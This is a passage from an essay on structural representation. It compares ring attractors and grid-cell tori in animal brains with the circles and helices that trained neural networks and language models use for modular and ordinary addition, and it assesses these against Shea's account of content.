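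A structural account would be needed if a point had no anchor of its own. Suppose a network were trained on text with every mention of Thursday removed. It could still learn that Friday comes two days after Wednesday and Saturday three days after. If it counts by single steps, it has to pass through a point between Wednesday and Friday that no word produces and that produces no word. A researcher labelling directions from texts would have no label for this point, but on a structural account it stands for the day after Wednesday. One could test this by moving the activation there and prompting for the next day. If the network answered "Friday", and "Saturday" for the day after that, the point would be playing Thursday's role.

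## Head-direction cells, ring attractors and grid cells

Head-direction cells in animals form a real ring that keeps working when nothing outside the animal anchors its points. Each cell fires fastest when the animal's head points in one direction, and together the cells cover the full circle. James Ranck discovered them in rats in the 1980s, and Taube, Muller and Ranck described them in two papers in 1990, according to the review *Neural encoding of large-scale three-dimensional space*. The cells follow the direction of the head, not of the body, according to *Allocentric directional processing in the rodent and human retrosplenial cortex*.

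The preferred directions depend on landmarks. In *The stimulus control of local enclosures and barriers over head direction and place cell spatial firing*, researchers recorded 30 head-direction cells in five rats and turned a cue card by 90 degrees. The cells' preferred directions usually turned with it. New surroundings can also change the directions, but the cells shift together, so two cells whose directions are 40 degrees apart stay 40 degrees apart. The landmark determines how far the whole set of directions rotates.

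### How a ring attractor works

The leading explanation is a network called a ring attractor. The cells can be drawn as a circle, ordered by preferred direction. Each cell excites cells with similar directions and inhibits the rest. A patch of activity, or bump, therefore sustains itself and suppresses activity elsewhere, so if two bumps form, the weaker one dies out. The position of the remaining bump represents the animal's heading, and a signal from the animal's turning moves the bump around the circle.

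A simple version has the equation

τ duᵢ/dt = −uᵢ + Σⱼ W(θᵢ − θⱼ) rⱼ + Iᵢ + τv Σⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ) rⱼ.

Here uᵢ is the drive to cell i, θᵢ is its preferred direction, and its firing rate rᵢ equals uᵢ, or zero if uᵢ is negative. The terms work as follows:

- −uᵢ makes the drive fade when nothing renews it, over a time set by τ.
- W(θᵢ − θⱼ) is the strength of the connection from cell j. With W(Δ) = cos Δ − 0.5, a cell excites cells within 60 degrees of its own direction and inhibits all the others.
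- Iᵢ is input from outside the ring. A constant amount for every cell keeps the ring active, and a landmark adds extra input at one place.
- The last term is the velocity input, where v is the speed of an anticlockwise turn. It excites cells on the anticlockwise side of the bump and inhibits those on the other side.

With eight cells spaced 45 degrees apart, a constant input of 0.293 and no turning, the following patterns sustain themselves exactly, and the other five cells stay silent.

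| Position of the bump | Cell at −45° | Cell at 0° | Cell at 45° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 11.7° | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 22.5° | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first row, for example, the middle cell gets 1.707 from the cosines, loses 1 to inhibition (half the total activity of 2), and gains 0.293 from outside, which adds up to 1. If something raises its rate to 1.2, its inputs add up to only 1.1, so the rate starts to fall back. The ring is an attractor because the network corrects changes that take the activity off the ring.

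The network doesn't correct movement along the ring. The three patterns in the table and all the patterns between them are equally stable, so the bump can store a heading between two cells. For the same reason, small random pushes add up, and the stored heading drifts.

When the animal turns, the velocity term moves the bump. The bump moves at exactly v if the network has very many cells, but slows by up to 15 per cent between cells if it has only eight. The network keeps a running total of the turns, much as the stepping network counts days, except that its steps can be any size.

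### The fly's compass

In fruit flies, the cells are physically arranged in a ring. In *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, Seelig and Jayaraman (2015) held a fly's head still while it walked on a floating ball, and turned the scene on a surrounding screen to match its steps. They recorded neurons whose branches divide the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped part of the brain, into 16 wedges. A single bump of activity about 82 degrees wide moved round the ellipsoid body as a bright stripe moved round the fly. A scene with many features also produced one bump of about the same width, so the ellipsoid body doesn't hold a picture of the scene.

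The angle between the bump and the stripe differed from fly to fly and occasionally changed between trials with the same fly. This offset is arbitrary, like the rotation of the weekday ring. A wedge's place in the brain can't be what makes it mean "stripe straight ahead", since in another fly a different wedge is active when the stripe is there.

When Seelig and Jayaraman suddenly moved the stripe by 60 or 120 degrees, the bump usually moved to restore its old offset from the stripe, although sometimes slowly. With two identical stripes, the bump tracked one and in a few cases switched to the other. In darkness it still moved as the fly turned, but errors built up. When the fly stood still in the dark, the bump sometimes kept its position for more than 30 seconds, even if the activity became so faint that the bump reappeared only when the fly moved again.

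The experiments in the dark show the structure without its anchor. These flies hadn't yet walked with a visual scene in the apparatus, so no landmark there had tied a wedge to a direction. The bump could still represent how far the fly had turned since the start, but it is much less clear that it represented a heading in the room. Once a landmark is visible, one anchor is enough for the whole ring, because the velocity input already determines which way the bump moves when the fly turns left. It determines how far the bump moves less firmly, since that distance varied between flies for a given turn in the dark.

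Separate neurons supply the velocity input. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* describes a population that carries the fly's turning speed and moves the bump in darkness. According to *A neural circuit architecture for angular integration in Drosophila* (2017), some of these neurons shift the bump clockwise and others anticlockwise. Without these neurons, the heading signal doesn't follow the fly's turns properly in the dark, and stimulating them shifts the signal predictably.

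Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, used optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons respond to light, to create an artificial bump in tethered, flying flies. The natural bump faded away as the artificial one formed. When the light went off, the new bump settled at a normal height, then stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly round the ring. If the cells merely competed to be the most active, with no special links between neighbours, the bump should sometimes have vanished and reappeared far away. The Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017) quotes Jayaraman calling this "the clearest, cleanest example that we have of a neural ring attractor".

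The equation above uses broad cosine connections because they simplify the arithmetic. Kim and colleagues found that narrower excitation with uniform inhibition fits the fly better. A 180-degree jump did not need significantly stronger light than a 90-degree jump, whereas broad cosine connections should make the longer jump harder.

These experiments don't establish that the fly uses the bump to steer. Kim and colleagues report that replacing it didn't significantly change the fly's behaviour. The tethered flies may not have needed a compass then, but Shea's account requires a task that the correspondence helps the fly perform. *Coordination through Inhibition* (2021) gives better evidence from freely moving flies that had to remember a direction. Disrupting the circuit that stabilises the bump impaired the flies in a different way from disrupting the circuit that updates it. A more direct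 test would turn the bump by 90 degrees and check whether the fly then set off 90 degrees away from its goal.

### The ring in sleeping mice

According to *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables with a handful of neurons* (2024), nobody has yet been able to measure how head-direction cells in mammals connect to each other. The evidence for a ring in mammals therefore comes from the cells' activity. The MIT neuroscientist Ila Fiete and her colleagues looked for a ring in recordings from the thalamus of seven mice (Medical Xpress, 2019). They treated the firing rates at each moment as a point in activation space. To find the shape these points formed, they placed a ball around each one, gradually enlarged the balls, and looked for holes that persisted over a wide range of sizes. One such hole, with no enclosed cavity, indicated a ring.

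They then fitted a closed curve to the cloud, marked it off in equal lengths, and read an angle from the nearest point on the curve at each moment. These steps did not use the mouse's head direction. The activity determined the angles only up to rotation and reflection, so the researchers had to choose a starting point and a direction round the ring. With those chosen, the angles matched the measured head direction very closely.

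Equal turns also corresponded to equal lengths along the ring. A network that adds up turns needs this property, because the same velocity input must produce the same change in heading wherever the bump starts.

During REM sleep, almost the same ring appeared, although the mouse was neither turning its head nor looking at landmarks. The activity wandered along the ring at random. In one mouse, the variance of the angle grew by 1.1 square radians per second, so after one second the angle had typically moved by about 60 degrees. In a matched model, independent noise in the neurons would produce 20 to 50 times less diffusion. A fluctuating velocity input could explain the difference.

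During non-REM sleep, the ring became a cone. The angle around the cone still followed the head-direction code, while the distance from its tip varied with overall firing rate. This resembles the weekday cone in language models.

*Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* (2024) describes the head-direction system in REM sleep as disengaged from the outside world while representing a drifting "virtual" head direction. The description is natural, because the same cells fire in the same combinations as when a waking mouse turns its head. But the bump of activity on the ring can't represent the sleeping mouse's actual heading, because it would then be wrong almost all the time, and no one regards this as a fault in the mouse.

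One answer is that the sleeping mouse's ring keeps its content from waking life but has no target, like a map in a drawer. This answer works better for relations between states than for single states. Two states a quarter of the way round the ring from each other still represent directions a quarter turn apart, because the waking mouse uses them that way. Single states get their directions from landmarks, and those directions may change when the mouse wakes in another room. The wandering alone gives the states no further content, but if some process uses it to maintain memories or keep the circuit in order, the success of that process might.

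### Grid cells and the torus

A grid cell fires at many places, which form a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor. Grid cells come in groups called modules. Within a module, the patterns have the same spacing and orientation but differ in where they start. *Hexagons all the way down* (2025) models a grid cell as a sum of three waves:

activity(x) = cos(k₁·(x − c)) + cos(k₂·(x − c)) + cos(k₃·(x − c)).

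Here x is the animal's position, c is a place where the cell fires, and k₁, k₂ and k₃ set the spacing and directions of the waves. If the animal moves by one repeat of the pattern, all three cosines return to their old values. The other cells in the module share these waves, so the activity of the whole module repeats as well.

A pattern that repeats along a corridor gives a ring of states. On a floor, the pattern repeats in two directions, and one rhombus contains every distinct state. Opposite edges of the rhombus represent the same states, so joining each pair gives a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

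Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, found this shape in six modules from three rats, using a method like the one with the growing balls. A torus should produce two lasting loops and an enclosed cavity, and all six modules had them while the rats searched for food in an open box. In five of the six, position on the torus predicted a cell's firing better than the rat's position in the box did.

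The torus also persisted on a track shaped like a wagon wheel, where the cells' hexagonal firing patterns became distorted. Cells kept nearly the same positions on the torus, with an average difference of 31.5 degrees between the two environments, compared with about 136 degrees for shuffled cells. Gardner and colleagues conclude that the distortion arises in the mapping between the floor and the torus, not in the torus itself. They found a torus in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. The module with no torus in either sleep stage had only 72 cells, which may have been too few to detect one.

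*Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* (2024) reports a similar separation of structure from anchor in head-fixed mice running on a wheel through a virtual track. Their grid cells kept the same torus from session to session, but the torus's alignment with the track shifted.

The mechanism is harder to infer from the shape. In simulations in *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* (2024), attractors with different geometries produced grid patterns of similar regularity and spacing. In *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) found that rhythmic activity is key to making the torus appear, while moving spikes by about 100 milliseconds makes little difference. The torus therefore depends on how the cells fire over time as well as on where they fire. Gardner and colleagues argue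 separately for an attractor because the torus persists in conditions where the relations among hippocampal place cells change. If those cells imposed the torus from outside, it should change too.

The torus raises a problem for the usual definition of a structural correspondence, which assigns one item to each vehicle, because a single state of the module corresponds to many places on the floor. One could assign the state the whole set of places, so that its content is "at one of these points". Alternatively, the content could be about movement. A small step north shifts the state by the same amount wherever the rat starts, so changes in the state reflect the rat's steps, although the state doesn't show how many times the grid pattern has repeated.

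### How several modules fix one place

Modules with different spacings can together identify a place that no single module can. Suppose a corridor has 60 places, numbered 0 to 59, and three modules repeat every 3, 4 and 5 places. Each module registers only the remainder when the place number is divided by its period. At place 37, the remainders are 1, 1 and 2, a combination that occurs nowhere else in the corridor.

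| Modules used | Places that remain possible |
| --- | --- |
| Period 5 | 2, 7, 12, 17, 22, 27, 32, 37, 42, 47, 52, 57 |
| Periods 5 and 4 | 17, 37, 57 |
| Periods 5, 4 and 3 | 37 |

If a, b and c are the remainders for periods 3, 4 and 5, the place is the remainder of

40a + 45b + 36c

after division by 60. For example, 40 + 45 + 72 = 157, which leaves 37. The formula works because 40 leaves 1 when divided by 3 and nothing when divided by 4 or 5, and the other two numbers do the same job for their own modules. Twelve module states (3 + 4 + 5) are therefore enough to distinguish 60 places. Periods that share a factor do worse: periods of 4 and 6 repeat together after 12 places, not 24.

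A single module's content is therefore coarse, although the modules' joint content is precise. Coarse content can still be determinate, since a state of the period-5 module can definitely represent "two places past a multiple of five" without representing any particular place. The module doesn't distinguish 2 from 37, but this doesn't make its content indeterminate in the way the frog's might be.

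The precision gained by combining modules makes errors larger. If the period-5 module moves from 2 to 3 by mistake, the formula gives 13 instead of 37, so an error of one place in that module moves the joint position by 24 places. If the module were always one place ahead, however, every joint position would shift by the same amount. The code would still be a perfect map of a corridor whose ends join, and a single known place would be enough to correct the shift.

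Real modules vary continuously and contain noise, so their joint range doesn't follow from whole-number arithmetic alone. Gardner and colleagues studied each module separately because an analysis of several together would require many more cells. The arithmetic gives the precision available to a process that combines the modules. On a structural theory such as Shea's, the brain has the joint content only if some process does combine them and the animal benefits from it. (Networks that encode numbers on circles with several periods face the same requirement.)

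### Is the structure part of the content?

The fly's compass is a good candidate for structural content, because the fly has neurons that respond to turns by moving the bump. Equal turns have similar effects wherever the bump starts, which is the systematic sensitivity that Shea requires. The correspondence between bump movements and turns also explains how a fly can keep its bearings in the dark. When the bump drifts, we can say what has gone wrong, because the ring still has the right order but the activity is in the wrong place on it.

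Once a fly has locked on to a landmark, each wedge correlates with a heading, and a researcher could use 16 labels to read the heading from the activity until the offset changes. Then all 16 labels are wrong by the same amount, which a plain list gives no reason to expect. A critic who thinks correlation is enough could appeal instead to the correlation between movements of the bump and turns of the fly. That seems to me to describe the evidence correctly, but it is a correlation between relations, so accepting it grants most of what the defender of structure wanted.

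Another critic could accept the mechanism but deny that it represents anything. On this view, the circuit adds up an input, and "heading" is a convenient name that experimenters give to the total. This is close to Egan's position on the frog. Medical Xpress quotes Fiete as saying that the brain "represents complex things in the world with simple shapes", and the critic can fairly reply that the recordings show only the shapes, and that calling them representations is an interpretation.

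The name isn't arbitrary, though, because the experimenters didn't choose the circuit's inputs, and flies with a damaged circuit have trouble with orientation in particular. But Seelig and Jayaraman couldn't tell whether the bump represented the fly's present heading or the one it was about to have, because their calcium signal was too slow. A faster recording might show which heading the bump matches better, but if both matches helped the fly, the philosophical question of which one it represents would remain.

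Researchers also differ in how firmly they claim that the brain computes with attractor networks. Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, argue that one can now say rigorously that the brain builds these networks and uses them to compute. *Generative AI as a transformational logic for cognitive neuroscience* (2026) more cautiously describes attractor dynamics as a potential substrate of cognitive computations. The stronger wording seems justified for the fly's ring, but the evidence that the brain uses the grid-cell torus is weaker than the evidence that the torus exists.

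### What carries over to a network without a body

A language model receives no velocity signal. When the model is asked which day is two days after Monday, the nearest equivalent is the word "two". The network would have to convert that word into a movement along the weekday ring, whereas a fly already has neurons whose activity varies with its turning speed.

The stability of the fly's bump has no close equivalent in a language model either. Cells in the ellipsoid body act on one another continuously, which restores the activity after a disturbance. A standard language model computes an activation in one layer and passes it to the next. Later layers might correct an activation that has left the weekday ring, but the ring's shape is no reason to expect them to. A weekday ring could still be useful without being an attractor, since a network that answers one question may not need to store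 a day for 30 seconds.

The rings are also anchored differently, since a fly can change its offset when the landmarks change, while training fixes the links between a language model's ring and the names of the days. Two separately trained models might place Monday at different angles and still give the same answers, which is the closest parallel to the differences in offset between flies.

The most useful lesson for research on language models is what kind of evidence to look for. Researchers could read a mouse's heading from the ring in its brain, but the neurons that shift the fly's bump gave them much better reason to think that the brain uses such a ring. The equivalent in a language model would be a component that converts the number of days in a question into a rotation of the weekday ring. Removing it should impair the model's answers about later days but not its ability to recognise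 "Monday".

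## How trained networks add with circles and helices

Small networks trained only on modular addition contain a close equivalent of the neurons that shift the fly's bump. Modular addition means adding two whole numbers, dividing the sum by a fixed number p (the modulus), and keeping the remainder. With a modulus of 7, 5 + 4 gives 2, because 9 leaves 2 after division by 7. A 12-hour clock uses a modulus of 12, so an eight-hour shift that starts at 9 ends at 5.

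In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how one network adds modulo 113. The network is a transformer, the design behind most language models, with a single layer. Each number is a separate token, and nothing in the input indicates that 5 is one more than 4. The first part of the layer, attention, copies information about the two numbers to the equals sign, where the network gives its answer. The second part, the MLP, passes the result through 512 units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces it with zero if it is negative. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible questions and tested it on the rest.

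### The Clock algorithm

According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network does the following:

1. It places each number a on a circle at (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k is the frequency, the number of times the points go round the circle as a runs from 0 to p.
2. It adds the angles of the two numbers, using the identities

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

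   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).
3. It gives every candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.
4. It adds up the scores from circles with different frequencies and picks the candidate with the highest total.

This procedure is now known as the Clock algorithm. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One would be enough with perfect precision, but 113 points on one circle are only 3.2 degrees apart. On the circle with frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high is next to the correct one and scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. If all five circles count equally, the correct answer totals 5 and the wrong one only 1.40, because most of the other circles put the two answers further apart.

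Nanda and colleagues tested this account and found that sums of the cosines in step 3 explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores. They also altered the network's calculations. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network much worse, while deleting everything except those five cut its loss (the measure of error that training reduces) by 70 per cent. The MLP passes on its results mainly along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Removing those ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

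This network meets both of Shea's conditions for an exploited correspondence. Later processing depends on the angles in the same way for every pair of numbers, and the match between adding angles and adding numbers explains why the answers are right. The network's task is clear, unlike a language model's. The network correctly answered nearly all the questions that weren't in its training data, so the objection that it might have stored its answers fails.

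For about the first 1,400 passes through the training questions, the network memorised answers and didn't use the five frequencies. Over the next 8,000 passes, it came to depend on the circles to answer the training questions, although it still did badly on new ones. It then lost the memorised answers, and its performance on new questions suddenly improved, a late jump that researchers call grokking. The circles therefore began to explain some of the network's success thousands of passes before anyone could have detected them by testing it on new questions. If Shea's conditions are right, the points on the circles acquired their content gradually during that period.

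Circles appear in many other studies of modular addition. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) contrasts them with a standard theory of trained classifiers, which predicts that p possible answers will spread over p − 1 dimensions. It also reports that the circle for the answers usually forms before the circle for the inputs has settled.

### A circle with 5 next to 0

With a modulus of 7 and a frequency of 3, each number is three steps around the circle from the one before, so the numbers are not in counting order.

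| Angle | 0° | 51.4° | 102.9° | 154.3° | 205.7° | 257.1° | 308.6° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

To add 5 and 4, the network adds 51.4 and 257.1 degrees and gets 308.6 (with rounding), which is the point for 2. It can do this without measuring an angle. The coordinates are (0.62, 0.78) for 5 and (−0.22, −0.97) for 4, so the identities give

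cosine: 0.62 × (−0.22) − 0.78 × (−0.97) ≈ 0.62,

sine: 0.78 × (−0.22) + 0.62 × (−0.97) ≈ −0.78.

These are the coordinates of 2. The next table gives the scores for all seven candidates, together with the scores from circles with frequencies 1 and 2.

| Candidate | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
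| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

On the circle with frequency 3, the numbers closest to 2, which are 1 and 3, get the lowest scores. If noise moved the result slightly around this circle, the network would answer 0 or 4. Neighbours on the circle differ by 5 modulo 7, because 3 × 5 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that neighbours differ by the number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by the frequency and divided by the modulus.

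Nearness on this circle therefore doesn't represent nearness in number. The network instead uses the composition of rotations. Rotating by the angle for one number and then by the angle for another gives the angle for their sum. This relation holds among three points and mirrors the relation "c is the remainder of a + b". Someone who assumed that neighbouring points stand for similar things, as they do on the weekday ring, would identify the shape correctly but misinterpret what it represents.

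Numbers, unlike days of the week, can be added together, so composition determines which point represents 0. This leaves six possible mappings, one for each frequency from 1 to 6. Anchoring any nonzero number to a point, such as the token "5" to the point at 51.4 degrees, narrows these to one.

This count assumes that an angle stands for the same number on the input and answer circles. If each circle could have its own mapping, we could also read every input as one higher and every answer as two higher. The mistakes would cancel, as they do when we shift the days of the week, so only the links to the tokens would rule this reading out.

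*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the algorithm as representing numbers as rotations and composing them. The experiments support the claim that the network uses rotations better than the claim that the rotations represent numbers. In training, the token "5" never stood for a larger amount than "4", and a network learning to predict positions on a 113-position dial would have exactly the same training data. The task gives the representations determinate content as positions in a cycle that can be added together, but nothing in it makes them quantities.

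A circle can also be used for multiplication. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that networks reduce modular multiplication to addition by using the discrete logarithm, which replaces each number with the exponent that produces it from a fixed base. With a modulus of 7 and a base of 3, the exponents from 0 to 5 give 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Multiplying 4 by 5 then means adding their exponents, which are also 4 and 5. The sum is 9, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 6. Raising 3 to the third power gives 27, which leaves 6 when divided by 7, as does 20, the ordinary product of 4 and 5. The six numbers fit on a circle in the order of their exponents, and combining rotations, as in addition, multiplies them. Earlier researchers had analysed such networks using the frequencies suited to addition and found a confusing mixture of all of them.

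### The Pizza algorithm

The Clock algorithm has to multiply values from one number by values from the other, which attention can do. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar transformers to add modulo 59, and fixed the attention in one so that it could only average the two inputs, not multiply their values. This network also placed the numbers on circles, but they concluded that it added them with a different algorithm, which they called Pizza.

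The average of two points on a circle is the point midway between them, somewhere inside the circle:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The part in the second bracket depends only on the sum, so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. The network can compute the answer from which line the midpoint is on, or which slice of the pizza it falls in. On the circle with frequency 3, the midpoint of 5 and 4 lies at an angle of 334.3 degrees. Doubling this and subtracting a full turn gives 308.6 degrees, the angle of the point for 2.

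To do this, the network needs absolute values, which units like those in an MLP compute easily, instead of products. But midpoints can be close to the centre, where the lines meet and are hard to tell apart. The score for a candidate is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor, which the Clock algorithm lacks, makes the score of the right answer depend on how far apart the two inputs are on the circle, as the pairs that add up to 2 show.

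| Pair | Score of the right answer, Clock | Score of the right answer, Pizza |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 and 2 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 3 and 6 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 5 and 4 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

With an even modulus, taking the midpoint fails completely for numbers opposite each other on the circle. On a twelve-hour dial, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10.

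Zhong and colleagues used these differences to tell the algorithms apart. They defined a measure, from 0 to 1, of how little the right answer's score depends on the distance between the inputs. It was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the ordinary one. They also measured how similarly small changes to each input affect a score, since the Pizza algorithm requires the effects to be the same. The similarity was 99 per cent in the network with fixed attention and 33 per cent in the ordinary one.

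They then removed all but one circle from the network with fixed attention. It answered 32.8 per cent of questions correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero for particular differences between a and b. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4 per cent, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually closer on another. The ordinary network answered every question correctly with three circles. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the scores of the network with fixed attention, and the Clock formula explained about 75 per cent. None of that network's three main circles had the numbers in order, and on one of them 0 and 1 were 17 steps apart.

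### One geometry or two

Two papers from 2025 argue that this division is misleading. McCracken and colleagues describe both algorithms as versions of a single procedure, in which each circle narrows the answer to a group of numbers and the circles together identify one. A unit that responds most to 0 on the circle with frequency 3 is also active for 5 and 2. Grid-cell modules narrow down a place similarly, but each module in that example gave an exact remainder. A prime modulus such as 7 or 113 has no smaller factors to give exact remainders, so each group consists of numbers that are close together on a circle. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles needed to separate the right answer clearly from the others grows only logarithmically with the modulus.

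The second paper compares shapes directly. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, start from the finding that the input to a unit in the first MLP layer, before any negative value becomes zero, is close to

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where φ and ψ are fixed for that unit. If φ and ψ are equal in every unit with the same frequency, the inputs to those units depend only on the midpoint of a and b, so the points for all the questions fill a disc. If φ and ψ are unrelated, the units preserve the positions of both numbers, and the points lie on a torus. The disc is a flattened version of the torus.

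Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had saved. In both, the units with a given frequency produced a disc, with over 99 per cent of the variance in two dimensions. Activity in the supposed Clock network was also strongest when a and b were close together, which was meant to identify a Pizza network. They found the same results in hundreds of networks that they trained themselves. Only networks that received the two numbers side by side, without adding them first, produced a torus. The paper concludes that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

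This conclusion is too strong if it means that nothing in the network has the angle of the sum. The disc describes the input to the MLP. The MLP's nonlinear step can produce the products that the angle identities need, and Nanda and colleagues found the sine and cosine of the sum in the MLP's output. The two networks of Zhong and colleagues also differed in how much their final scores depended on the distance between the inputs, which a shared disc doesn't explain. It seems safer to say that the networks begin the calculation in the same way and may finish it differently.

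Even if one network did use the Clock algorithm and another the Pizza algorithm, the point at 51.4 degrees would still represent 5 in both. On Shea's account, the point's content depends on which relation in the domain explains the network's success, and in both cases that relation is modular addition. The networks exploit different relations among their own points, one by composing rotations and the other by finding the line that a midpoint lies on. Two people who add 37 and 48 by different methods can likewise mean the same numbers.

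The midpoint itself is harder to interpret, because only the Pizza network needs it. Its direction represents the sum. Its length varies with the distance between the inputs on the circle and so carries information about that distance, but by Shea's second condition the length does not represent the distance. The network would do better if every midpoint were equally long, so the variation explains its failures rather than its successes.

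A philosopher who thinks that content depends on everything a state causes would have to say that 5 means something different in the two networks. This view makes content very fine-grained. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in a network's width or attention strength could switch it from one algorithm to the other, so 5 might mean something different in a slightly wider network. The shared disc makes the view even less attractive, since there may be no sharp boundary at which the meaning could change.

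### A helix of numbers in language models

Language models learn to add from ordinary text, where sums are a tiny part of what they have to predict. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which correctly answered 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent of sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, respectively.

A Fourier transform, which finds the repeating periods in a series of values, showed strong periods of 2, 5 and 10 in GPT-J's activations for the numbers up to 360. From 0 to 99, the activations also moved steadily along one direction. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore modelled the activation for a number a as a weighted combination of

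a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

With one period, this describes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. With four periods, it describes a line plus four circles, though the circle with period 2 has only two points, one for even numbers and one for odd. Kantamneni and Tegmark included the period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base ten.

If the model adds by rotating these circles, then 37 + 48 works as follows.

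| Period | Angle of 37 | Angle of 48 | Sum, less full turns | What it says about the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 0° | a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 133.2° | 172.8° | 306° | 85 or 185 |

This method doesn't carry from one column to the next. The circle with period 100 gives the answer up to a multiple of 100, and the linear part could distinguish 85 from 185. But consecutive numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on that circle, so a little noise could turn 85 into 84 or 86. They are 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 10, and 180 degrees apart on the one with period 2. Unlike the periods of 3, 4 and 5 in the grid-cell example, the periods of 2, 5 and 10 don't extend the range of the code, because they all divide 100. They can only protect the answer from noise.

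Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run of a model into another. They gave the model a sum with a different first number, replaced the activation for that number with the helix's prediction for the original one, and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. In GPT-J, patching in the model's own activation for the original number raised the score by 8.34, and patching in the helix's prediction raised it by 7.21. The increase was 6.83 for the circles without the line, 6.13 for a matching number of principal components, and 3.09 for a polynomial. Removing the helix from the activation did about as much damage as removing the whole activation.

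The researchers then traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the helices for a and b to the end of the question. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into an answer. At some layers, a nine-parameter helix for the sum predicted the activation's effect better than 27 principal components did.

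The better evidence that the helix meets Shea's conditions comes from inside the MLPs. Replacing the activation for one number with the helix's prediction for another is only a position test, which a model with stored answers would also pass. In the MLPs, the inputs to the most important units rise and fall with a, b and a + b in periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced those inputs with fitted waves, the model kept about three quarters of its performance. This is roughly what we would expect if the units responded to angles in the same way for every number. However, they couldn't isolate the step that turns two helices into one, which they suppose uses the angle identities. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

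The helix probably meets the conditions for addition in GPT-J, though the first condition is less certain than in the small networks. The case is weaker for other tasks. When GPT-J had to divide by 5, multiply by 1.5 or solve x − a = 0, the helix had less effect than the same number of principal components. The helix may still represent the number in those tasks, but it leaves out something the model uses.

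Even for addition, the circle with period 10 could represent either of two things. An angle of 252 degrees could stand for the remainder 7 after division by ten, which is a fact about the number, or for the final digit 7, which is a fact about how the number is written. These always match in base ten, and both explain the right answers. Studying a model that also works with numbers in another base might help decide between them.

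### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama 3 models. It looked at single units and concluded that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics", which seems to leave no room for a helix. Each heuristic is a rule with a simple condition, such as that the first number is even, or that the answer is between 150 and 180. A unit with the second condition becomes active for 226 − 68 and slightly raises the scores of the answers in that range, including the correct one, 158. Many weak rules together give the correct answer the highest score.

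In Llama 3 8B, about 200 units in each middle and later layer, or 1.5 per cent of the layer's units, were enough to do arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues used an automatic procedure to match these units to rules. A unit matched a rule if the questions that most activated it overlapped enough with those the rule covered, and 91 per cent of the units matched at least one rule. Turning off all the units for one rule reduced accuracy on the questions that rule covered by an average of 29 points, from about 95 per cent, and had less effect on other questions.

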